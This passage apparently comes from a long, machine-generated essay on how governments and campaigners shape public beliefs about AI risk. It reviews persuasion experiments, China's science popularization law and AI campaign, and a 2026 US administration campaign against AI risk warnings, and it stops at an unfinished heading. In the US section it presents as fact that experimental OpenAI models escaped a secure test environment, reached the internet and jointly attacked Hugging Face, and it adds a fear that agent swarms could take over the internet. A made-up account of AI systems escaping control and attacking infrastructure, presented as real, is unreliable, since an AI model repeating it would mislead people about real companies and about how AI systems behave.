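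This research may not apply to AI. Unemployment has a true value that statisticians estimate with known methods, whereas estimates of alignment risk concern the future and experts disagree about how to make them. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues note that credibility sometimes fell when experimenters introduced uncertainty by presenting conflicting or changing information. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies of environmental health risks that also found mixed reactions when a government gave a range. In one, a majority thought the range was a sign of honesty. In a similar follow-up, no more people agreed than disagreed that the government was honest, and about a third thought that discussing a range made the government seem less competent.

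### Benefits, dangers and present harms

An official can also influence opinion by choosing which true facts to mention. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested the effect of such choices in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They divided a representative sample of 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI reduces energy use, for example by making buildings more efficient. Another two read that AI uses as much electricity as whole nations, and the fifth read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

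People who read neither text gave an average rating of 8.5. The positive text raised it by 20.5 points and the negative one lowered it by 29.4. Both texts can be true, since AI can save energy in offices while data centres use a great deal of it, yet their readers ended up about 50 points apart, a quarter of the whole scale.

Opinions about policy moved much less. Brodeur and colleagues say in their summary that positive messages lowered support for regulating AI companies, but the drop was only 4.2 points on another 200-point scale. If the message had no effect, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the result misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The negative text raised support for regulation by 5.4 points, which meets that threshold. The positive text had a clearer effect on support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling,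 which rose by 15.4 points, but that question, unlike the one about regulation, was on nearly the same subject as the text.

In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and gave most of them one of three invented political statements about AI and automation. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised support for the technology. The pessimistic one predicted worse jobs and promised protection for workers, and the balanced one did some of both. Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Because each statement combined a prediction with a promise, the experiment cannot show which part people responded to.

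People who had been hopeful about the technology responded more to the pessimistic statement, and those who had been gloomy responded more to the optimistic one, so the statements did not push people further towards the views they already held. None of the statements made people more willing to act, and reading the optimistic or the balanced one reduced willingness to sign a petition by about three percentage points.

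A common objection to warnings about human extinction is that they distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. A control group saw no headlines. Every other participant saw five, with their opening lines, all on one topic: catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read different content in the same style.

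The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which gives the objection some support. But that effect was borderline significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses, and it did not appear in the third, larger experiment. In every group in the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

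This is fairly good evidence that reading about one danger does not make people take another less seriously. It is weaker evidence about politics, because people can rate both dangers highly, but a regulator who spends more on one may have to spend less on the other. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

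People may also trust good news about AI less than good news about other science. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports a spring 2024 experiment in which 1,491 members of a representative American panel read three short news items, on language, medicine and dating. Half read about advances in AI, such as a program that detects cervical cancer in images, and the rest read about advances in the same fields that did not involve AI. People trusted the AI advances less, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest in dating. Differences in excitement were the strongest explanation for the gap in medicine, and differences in fear were the strongest for the gap in language.

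The study compares reactions to two kinds of news but has no group that read nothing, so it can't show whether learning about AI raises or lowers trust. The two sets of articles also described different inventions, so a reader who distrusts a romance with a chatbot may be reacting to that product rather than to AI as a whole.

The table gives each of the main effects as a share of the full scale so that readers can compare them. For a yes-or-no question, this is the change in percentage points.

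| Study | Message | Question | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | Negative, on the environment | AI's effect on the environment | −15% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Positive, on the environment | AI's effect on the environment | +10% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Negative, on the environment | Regulating AI companies | +3% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Positive, on the environment | Regulating AI companies | −2% (not significant) |
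| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines about catastrophe | AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | +6% to +7% |
| Battiston and colleagues | Pessimistic statement | Whether politicians should intervene | +7% |
| Battiston and colleagues | Optimistic statement | Whether politicians should intervene | −3% |

Only the effects on beliefs about the environment are large. Most people had probably not thought much about AI's electricity use before, and they were asked about it right after reading a text that more or less gave them the answer. The other effects are modest, though a shift of seven percentage points in what voters want would matter politically if it lasted.

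### Warnings about loss of control

Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent after Soares's talk at Harvard in March 2026. The average rose by only about six points, and 61 percent of the 89 people gave the same answer before and after. The median rose more because people chose one of seven bands on the form, and the researchers counted each band at its midpoint. The median could therefore only stay the same or jump to the midpoint of another band, and the middle answer moved from the band of 40 to 60 percent to the next one up.

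The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, although the Harvard form asked people to assume that companies would go on developing AI largely unimpeded. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. People who attend a talk about extinction may be easier to persuade than others, or harder because many of them already agree with the speaker, so the result can't be adjusted to give an estimate for the general public.

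A comparison group that heard a talk on something else would have helped show how much of the rise came from the arguments. Some of the Harvard audience may have raised their estimates because they felt the speaker or the other attendees expected it, though the poll was anonymous. Another 40 people filled in only the first form. If many of them were unconvinced and left early, the results from the 89 who filled in both would make the talk look more persuasive than it was.

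At the start of the event, newcomers and people who knew the subject well gave similar estimates, but by the end the newcomers' estimates were higher. If the more knowledgeable people were better judges, the talk moved newcomers away from the best available answer. However, the more knowledgeable people may have just been more set in their views.

Reading alone can also change opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' opinions. For example, some participants read that nobody fully understands how language models "think", while others read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to opinions among the 718 Americans who read texts of this kind. To check that their method could detect a change, the researchers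 gave 97 other people a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about catastrophic risks and severe harms from AI.

Those 97 people came to see AI's effect on society less positively and became less confident that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors of about 147,000 to 1 for the first change and 37 to 1 for the second. A Bayes factor here measures how much better the data fit a change in opinion than no change, not how large the change was. The researchers asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading and analysed the Doomsday group on its own, so the difference in questions may account for part of the safety-testing result.

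The evidence was too weak to show whether opinions had changed on the possibility of humans losing control of AI, the part of the experiment closest to alignment risk. The group may have been too small to show a modest effect. People who read frightening articles may also conclude that AI is bad for society without accepting the argument that it could escape control.

Campaigners have found that warning about extinction is a poor way to win public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that the existential risk theme did worst in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children did best. They attribute this partly to people avoiding thoughts of death and struggling to grasp exponential growth. They want the public to demand regulation, and they recommend talking about harms that people can easily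 imagine.

That may be sound advice for a campaign, but it could make the public's beliefs less accurate. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that people judge an event to be common if they can easily recall an example, so a widely reported suicide linked to a chatbot can make such deaths seem more common than they are. They still consider such stories useful for drawing attention to AI, "regardless of how common they may be". A government that wanted to reassure people could exploit the same tendency by publicising the case of a patient whom AI had helped to cure.

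### Moving opinion and improving it

None of these experiments on AI measured calibration, so it is unclear whether a rise of 0.28 points in the perceived danger of catastrophe made people's beliefs more accurate. It would have done so only if they had previously underestimated the danger.

Battiston and colleagues tested people's knowledge of AI and paid for correct answers. They asked whether systems such as ChatGPT work by prediction, by a fixed set of rules, or by a kind of intelligence that copies the human brain. In the group that read no political statement, only 24 percent chose prediction, the correct answer, which is fewer than the third expected from guessing. This suggests that many people had a definite but wrong idea of how the technology works. But the researchers asked the question before anyone read a statement, so the answers can't show whether optimistic or pessimistic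 politicians leave people better informed.

Confidence, which is easier to measure, rose at Harvard. But in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, people who read any of the texts rated themselves as less informed about AI and the environment, by about four to five points out of 100. That may be a healthy reaction to learning that a subject is more complicated than it looked. A one-sided text therefore changed people's opinions considerably while making them feel less informed.

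Warnings attached to chatbots raise the same problem on a smaller scale. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) sets out an experiment on people looking for health information. It predicts that people who learn why language models go wrong will trust the models less but feel more confident in deciding when to rely on them. That confidence is useful only if people also get better at telling good answers from bad ones.

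Researchers could measure calibration by asking people how sure they are of claims already known to be true or false, such as that a given AI system passed a given safety test. They could then compare how well confidence matched accuracy among readers of a candid official message and readers of a promotional one. Nobody can yet check estimates of human extinction this way, but a message that makes people overconfident about present systems is unlikely to help them judge future ones carefully.

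### Who delivers the message

Brodeur and colleagues also tested whether the messenger mattered. Half the readers of each text saw it as a scientist's own account, and the other half as a journalist's report. The positive text raised opinions of AI's environmental effect by 20.4 points when it came from the scientist and by 20.7 when it came from the journalist. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and one such result could easily be chance. An earlier experiment on home heating, which they cite, also found that the content of a message mattered but the messenger did not.

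These two messengers were rather similar, though, since both were passing on scientific findings and neither had an obvious stake in the success of AI. A ministry that wants an AI industry to grow does have such a stake, so a careful listener should give its reassurance less weight, as with the promotional agency in the earlier worked example. Listeners who respond the same way to a candid source and a promotional one are ignoring information they need. A small source effect may therefore be a sign of poor calibration when one messenger is much more trustworthy than the other.

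People distinguish between sources when researchers ask them to. In the BBC experiment, readers rated the official statisticians 5.3 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the journalist 4.6. But such ratings don't show whom people will follow. In the nuclear power experiment, the less trusted text attracted more support. A government could be distrusted in every poll and still shape opinion, particularly on a subject people have not thought about.

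Few studies have tested whether it could do so on AI. Battiston and colleagues did not compare their political statements across messengers, so their results cannot show whether the source matters. Zhang (2026), *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an April 2026 experiment that did compare governments with other sources. In it, 635 Chinese adults each looked for 40 seconds at a mock post from the social network Weibo. The post described either a visible or an invisible AI risk and came from a government, scientists, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI. Participants rated their trust in AI and in science before and after reading, and also rated their fear of AI and the credibility of the information.

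Zhang's data page gives no results. The twelve groups had about 53 people each, or about 106 for each source. With samples of that size, a comparison of two sources' credibility ratings would more often than not fail to detect a difference smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. The differences in trust between the two nuclear power texts were smaller than that. Some participants may also have been reluctant to rate a government post as unreliable on a Chinese survey platform.

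## China's science popularization law and its AI campaign

The class on GM crops for civil servants in Nanhai was a small part of a national system. China's legislature made science popularization a legal duty in June 2002, and on 25 December 2024 it revised the law for the first time. Xinhua's *China revises law to boost science popularization* (2024) reports that the science minister justified the revision by saying that people underestimated the importance of the work, that there was too little initiative, and that there were too few good products and services.

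### What the law requires

The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Popularization of Science and Technology* (2024) covers the spread of scientific knowledge, methods, ideas and "the spirit of science". Article 3 puts this work under the "comprehensive leadership" of the Communist Party, and Article 4 gives it equal standing with scientific innovation. Under Article 7, government offices, the armed forces, companies and neighbourhood committees must carry out popularization. Every September is National Science Popularization Month. The science ministry plans and inspects the work. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an official federation of scientific societies, organises much of it and leads a national programme to raise scientific literacy.

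The law's aims, listed in Article 1, include better scientific literacy, technological self-reliance and economic development, but not warning people about dangerous technologies. Lecturers can serve these aims honestly, and Article 11 also tells the state to guide citizens towards "scientific and rational thinking", which might make people harder to persuade. But the law gives lecturers more reason to explain what AI can do than what could go wrong with it. Article 6 forbids anyone to harm national interests in the name of popularization, and a cautious lecturer might take that as a reason not to question a technology the government has made a priority. However, Peng Chunyan, a researcher at a centre under the science ministry, told Xinhua that the more advanced a technology is, the more attention its possible harms need.

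Officials judge the programme largely by national surveys of scientific literacy. According to China Daily's *China's science month draws billions with theme of innovation* (2026), 17 percent of people aged 18 to 69 were scientifically literate in 2025, and 49 percent had a basic level. The scientifically literate share was 10.6 percent in 2020. The surveys test whether people know some science and understand how scientists work, but they don't measure how dangerous people think AI is. Allum and colleagues found that people who know more science are only slightly more favourable towards it, so a rise in literacy is weak evidence of how people view AI.

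### Lectures, lessons and museums

CAST launched the 2026 month together with 34 other bodies, and AI was one of the main topics, according to China News Service (2026). In *China Science Daily*, Ji Hongmei (2026) described what one professional society, the China Computer Federation, planned to do. Volunteers led by senior scientists would visit primary and secondary schools across the country. Some would lecture along the route of the Communists' Long March, which had ended 90 years earlier. Others would travel to border regions, including Kashgar in the far west and Mohe in the far north, to give talks on AI, run programming exercises and donate books. The federation also invited teachers and researchers to submit AI courses of at least 15 lessons, and videos of 3 to 15 minutes. It was building a billion-yuan computer museum, which it planned to open at the end of November.

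Existing museums ran a larger programme. Hou Huijing (2026) reported in the same newspaper that the China Science and Technology Museum and its partners held 19,013 activities that September. They worked with 3,124 schools and with 1,654 research institutes, companies and societies, and counted about 73 million attendances in person and online.

For the whole month, CAST reported more than 360,000 activities, over 2 million participating science and technology workers, and an audience of more than 10 billion. The audience figure is a count of attendances (*renci* in Hou's report), so someone who watches seven videos is counted seven times. China Daily mistakenly reports it as a number of people, which would exceed the world's population. Ten billion attendances is about seven for each person in China, or about 28,000 for each activity. Few lectures draw that many people, so most of the attendances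 must have been online. The computer federation's 2025 figures show a similar imbalance, with just over 50,000 people attending in person and a media reach of 330 million.

The totals also cover quantum technology, medicine and many other subjects, so they don't show how many people heard about AI. The number of activities each September rose from over 200,000 in 2024 to over 360,000 in 2026, but this increase doesn't show what people thought afterwards. The American organisers of the 1955 exhibition in Tokyo, by contrast, asked visitors some questions as they entered and left.

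### Errors, misuse and lost jobs

At the launch of the computer federation's programme, its secretary-general, Tang Weiqing, said that young people above all needed good judgement, because AI produces many "hallucinations" (fluent but invented answers) that could mislead them. Pupils can check this candid warning for themselves. Tang and a colleague also warned that people who don't understand AI may quickly fall behind, a worry about having too little AI.

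Officials also speak openly about misuse. In spring 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, began a four-month campaign against people who use AI to spread disinformation or violate children's rights, as Yicai Global's *China Launches Campaign to Rectify Improper AI Content Production* (2026) reports. In such cases a person is to blame, and the state can present itself as the solution.

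Official messages about jobs conflict. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) describes *People's Daily* articles that present data labelling and training industrial robots as exciting new work. But an official AI safety framework from September 2025 had predicted "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, calls this prediction blunt, in contrast to the vague wording of the year before. In October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to be prudent about how widely and quickly they deploy AI in labour-intensive industries. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) reports that the council's guidelines also ask for checks on how many jobs a major AI project might put at risk, and encourage employers to warn workers early and help them find other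 work.

So the government has not hidden this risk. Its warning could also earn it trust if it proves right, as in the earlier worked example. But The Next Web's *China's state-run Workers' Daily calls for a 'dam' to protect labour rights* says the government has reportedly been warning employers not to cut jobs openly. If employers respond by cutting jobs quietly, the public will find it harder to see how large the problem is.

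### Loss of control, at home and abroad

President Xi gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, published as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). He said AI should be "always under human control" and called for measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this is Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically about AI.

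It is unclear whether Xi meant alignment risk. Arcesati notes that "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" may refer to flaws in the systems themselves, but an essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before seemed to use the term human control more broadly, to include preserving people's judgement and power. Xi also did not explain how people might lose control of AI or how likely that was, so listeners could not learn from the speech how seriously to take the danger.

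Chinese speakers had used stronger language abroad for years, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects examples. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the United Nations Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Council that the world must keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and must be able to press the stop button. In Shanghai, Xi called AI a "fine steed" that should gallop with speed and stability.

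Soares, the speaker at Harvard, heads MIRI, which compiled the list to show that China is willing to cooperate on AI. The list therefore isn't evidence of how typical these statements are. MIRI's summary that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control" is also a little stronger than his words.

China's AI safety body mostly addresses foreigners too. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing, launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that its main function was to represent China in international discussions. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it showed few signs of testing AI systems itself, though several of its members do. Safety comes before development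 in its English name but after it in the Chinese one. Singer and colleagues believe that its experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks, but that the government supports it mainly to take part in global discussions.

The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports on a Pew survey of more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. In several of these countries, including Bangladesh, Malaysia and Pakistan, people trusted China more than the United States to regulate AI responsibly. The survey can't show whether Chinese speeches contributed to that trust.

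What China says about AI at home and abroad partly overlaps. Arcesati notes that Xi was addressing both audiences in Shanghai, and three days later state television discussed his speech, including the "governance challenges" of AI, in CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026). Foreign warnings also reach Chinese readers. In late September 2026, a story about the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urging caution over AI was among the week's ten most-read on ScienceNet, the Chinese news site that carried Hou's report. But neither Hou's nor China Daily's account of the popularization month mentions any danger from AI, and Ji's account of the computer federation's plans mentions hallucinations but not loss of control. These few news reports are weak evidence about 360,000 events, and some lecturers may well have discussed loss of control.

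### Rules against negative emotions

On 22 September 2025, during the first popularization month, the Cyberspace Administration announced a campaign against "maliciously inciting negative emotions" online, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing's War on Negative Energy*. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) reports that four influencers with tens of millions of followers each had disappeared from Chinese social media within a week of the announcement. The regulator ran a shorter campaign in February 2026. Its targets included the misuse of AI and posts that amplified people's fears of marriage and childbearing, according to Jiang's *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (2026).

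These campaigns could discourage people from discussing AI's risks, although they were not about AI and don't show that China forbids such discussion. Someone who wants to post that AI will ruin young people's prospects can't easily tell whether a moderator will consider the post malicious.

The closest thing to a documented limit on AI pessimism is a commentary in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, whose headline Sheehan translates as "AI Must be Controllable, and Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable". It told online platforms to stop playing up the idea that people who don't use AI will be left behind. It also told technology companies not to exaggerate what AI can do or ignore security risks, so it was aimed at more than pessimism. A few months later, the computer federation used much the same warning about being left behind to argue for more popularization.

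### What Chinese people think of AI

In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, China's two most prestigious (*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, 2024). They compared the answers with those of American adults in polls from 2022 and 2023. Some questions were worded differently, so small gaps in the table mean little.

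| Percentage who | Chinese students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| expected more good than harm from AI | 80 | 35 |
| were not very worried about AI in their daily lives | 49 | 72 |
| supported a six-month pause on large AI systems | 35 | 51 to 61 |
| wanted the government to regulate AI | 85 | 55 to 82 |
| thought AI could threaten the human race | 17 | 44 |
| thought AI would one day be more intelligent than people | 50 | 67 |

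The students were far more optimistic about AI's overall effect, yet fewer of them were relaxed about its effect on their own lives. They also ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults had ranked AI last too, in answer to a nearly identical question, and a ranking doesn't show how likely people think a danger is. When Corvino and Li asked which risks of AI concerned the students most, existential risk came third overall, after surveillance and misinformation.

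A student could take alignment risk seriously, putting the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent (the median among AI researchers in 2023), and still reasonably think that AI would probably do more good than harm. The survey had no question about probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the students were well calibrated.

Niu, Masduki and colleagues (2023), in *The key factors impacting on science communication effects*, surveyed 531 people who had read articles about AI from popular science accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. Readers who saw AI as uncertain or risky scored slightly higher on a combined measure of how much they had heard about AI, understood it, thought about it and meant to act on what they read, although the researchers had expected them to get less out of the articles. Among readers who had little trust in the accounts, those who saw AI as more uncertain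 also saw it as riskier. This was apparently not the case among readers who trusted the accounts, though the paper's printed figures for that group contradict its text.

If that pattern is real, a trusted source could admit uncertainty about AI without alarming its readers. But Niu and colleagues excluded people who had not read such articles, so they could not test whether reading them changes anyone's mind. They relied on readers' ratings of their own understanding. Their measure of perceived risk included a fear that the articles' writers exaggerate or play down AI, which is distrust of the writers more than fear of the technology. They also counted an intention to buy AI products as a sign of successful science communication, but a reader can buy one without understanding its risks.

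### Other explanations for the optimism

China's optimism about AI predates the campaign. In an Ipsos survey published in January 2022, which Corvino and Li cite, 78 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks, the highest share in any country polled. The law was revised nearly three years later. In September 2026, Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) gave a figure of 69 percent, from a survey it did not name. The two surveys may not be comparable, so the lower figure is only weak evidence of a fall, but the figures show no rise that the campaign could explain.

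Popularization under the 2002 law may have helped create the earlier optimism. But the same system promoted GM food, which only about one in eight people in Cui's 2016 survey supported.

Experience of rapid growth is a more promising explanation. Sheehan notes that China's GDP per person grew 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, and that technology repeatedly disrupted people's work during that time, but most ended up with better jobs. In *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, Wei (2026) similarly points to differences in young people's economic outlooks and job prospects. Xinhua itself suggests practical benefits, legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change as reasons, and doesn't mention popularization. Corvino and Li also find that Chinese optimism resembles that of other developing countries, where China's law does not apply.

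If growth produced the optimism, worse job prospects should erode it, and there are signs that they have. In Chan and Fu (2026), *Workers in China worry over being replaced*, a programmer in Beijing recalls his boss asking whether AI could soon replace people in coding jobs. Two weeks later, he and about 160 colleagues lost their jobs. Sheehan asked about a dozen Chinese AI policy specialists to rank seven risks in early 2024 and again in early 2026, and the effect on jobs rose from sixth place to second. Anecdotes and the views of so few specialists are limited evidence, but Semafor's *China tries to balances AI push with job displacement fears* reports that the government is also concerned about public anxiety over job losses.

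The surveys may also overstate how optimistic the country is. Students at the two best universities can expect good careers in an AI economy, and Corvino and Li warn against generalising from them. Ipsos describes its online respondents in China as more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Factory workers and older farmers may have quite different views.

Some students may also have answered cautiously for fear that the authorities could trace them. Their responses were anonymous, but they had to give their WeChat IDs to receive a payment of 3 to 20 yuan. The effect would have to be large to explain the result. If only 60 percent of the students were really optimistic, half of the others would have had to pretend for the figure to reach 80 percent. The students also chose surveillance as their greatest concern about AI, although their government has invested heavily in surveillance,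 and more than a third supported a pause in AI development, which their leaders want to speed up. Students who were anxious to please the government would probably have answered differently.

Researchers could check this with a list experiment. Half of the respondents see three harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a fourth, such as "AI will do more harm than good". Nobody has to reveal an opinion on the fourth statement, but if the second group's average count is 0.3 higher, about 30 percent of people agree with it.

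Testing the campaign itself would require a comparison group. Zhang's April 2026 experiment tested reactions to a single mock post, which is very different from a term of lessons. The computer federation could randomly choose which schools its lecturers visit first, then ask pupils at those schools and at schools still waiting for a visit the same questions. If some questions had known answers, such as how often a particular chatbot invents facts, the results would show whether the lectures had made pupils better at judging AI, as well as more enthusiastic about it.

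## The US administration's 2026 campaign against AI risk warnings

News reports on China's popularization programme hardly mention loss of control over AI. In September 2026 the US administration attacked warnings about loss of control, mostly in social media posts and television interviews.

Worry about AI had been growing since July, when experimental OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, reached the internet and together attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had resigned. His post accused Anthropic and his earlier employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*).

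Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he cited AI's growing ability to build its successors and the Hugging Face attack. He feared that a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also called for a slower pace.

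President Donald Trump replied that weekend, during a visit to Ireland, that "negative forces" were raising the subject. On Monday 14 September he posted about AI six times on Truth Social, his social network. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes him calling the idea of an AI takeover a hoax even wilder than the "Global Warming Scam". He wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) reports that Trump assured the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". But he insisted that he was not playing down the risk, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026).

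Trump then tried to rename AI. On 19 September he asked his followers to choose between "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence. By 8 October he had settled on "Super Intelligence" and called people "THE ENEMY" if they still said "artificial intelligence". Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), citing Axios, reports that his own White House was still using the older term. The new name is an odd choice for reassuring people, because safety researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than humans, which is what Coxon had warned about.

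### Who spoke for the government

Much of the campaign was about effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Its members have long worked on malaria and farm-animal welfare, and many now work on AI safety. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes officials casting effective altruists as the enemy. A post from the Defense Department's technology account on X illustrates the article. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quotes the department's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism".

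| Speaker | Message | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department account on X | "Americanism, not effective altruism" | Official account |
| Emil Michael, under secretary of defense | The push for AI safety comes from a "pretty dystopian" ideology | Official, in a Fox News interview |
| President Trump | An AI takeover is a "hoax" | Elected official, on his own social network |
| Vice President JD Vance | AI companies' calls for regulation are a "Trojan horse" | Elected official speaking politically |
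| David Sacks, venture capitalist | Campaigners are using a "fear-mongering playbook" | Outside adviser |

Trump's posts count as government-directed communication, even though they read like campaign speeches, because he runs the government whose policy he was defending. US propaganda law restricts how agencies spend public money, so it applies more readily to the Defense Department's account than to his posts.

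Sacks's role is harder to classify. He used to be the White House "AI czar" and now co-chairs the president's board of technology advisers, but *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by 'fear-mongering playbook'* (Rozen, 2026) calls him an outside adviser. He had been making his argument for at least ten months. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured public distrust of AI. In the week before Trump's posts, he went on Fox and called Coxon's warning "a well-orchestrated media op", according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump and His Advisor Describe Criticism of AI as a Shadowy Plot*. Trump may therefore have taken the idea from Sacks.

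In late September, a memo attacking effective altruism circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work at the White House. The adviser accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families" and named Amodei as one of its founders, though Amodei denies being a member. The memo was written to brief insiders, and a journalist made it public.

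All the public messages were signed, so they were promotion and not covert propaganda. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that, in separate campaigns lasting more than a year, companies or lobbying groups had probably paid over 80 influencers to share articles favourable to the AI industry, including some that attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not disclose the payments. Model Republic traces some of the campaigns to groups linked to technology investors and to a Trump adviser, but that is not evidence that the government commissioned or paid for them.

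### The administration's argument

Trump's economic argument is that AI is funding a huge construction boom that a slowdown would end. In a post quoted by Stan (2026) in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, he called AI and data centres "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". Roytburg (2026), in *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'*, reports that shares in Nvidia and other chipmakers fell by more than 3 percent that Monday, as investors considered how slower development would affect demand for chips. But shares in Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose the same day, so investors did not expect a slowdown to hurt the whole industry.

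The argument about China is stronger, and even someone who fears AI can accept it. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June Sacks put America's lead at six to nine months. If that is right and only American companies paused for a year, Chinese companies would be ahead by the end of it. The world would then face much the same danger from systems that Americans had less influence over.

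This is a reason not to slow down alone, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary or count against a slowdown that both countries agree to. Altman had asked for the government's help with international coordination, but Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown, according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Trump also wrote that President Xi had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. He did not say where Xi had announced this, and in July Xi had publicly called for measures to prevent loss of control.

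The administration also argues that some companies stand to gain from fear of AI. Regulation would require safety teams and lawyers that large developers can afford and smaller competitors can't. Gil Luria, a technology analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, thinks that rules written with a lot of help from OpenAI and Anthropic could protect them from competition. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, so it had a great deal to gain from friendly rules. Trump's own version of the argument is weaker. He asked why industry leaders would call for regulation that would bankrupt them, but if it would, they can't be seeking it for profit.

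Instead of new regulation, Sacks thinks developers should be responsible for the safety of their products and liable for any harm, and that companies worried about the pace can slow down by themselves. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that the European Union has also chosen strict product liability, with rules starting in December 2026. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harms it could be made to pay for. It works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and no one could sue after human extinction. Amodei thought a swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

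### What "hoax" claims

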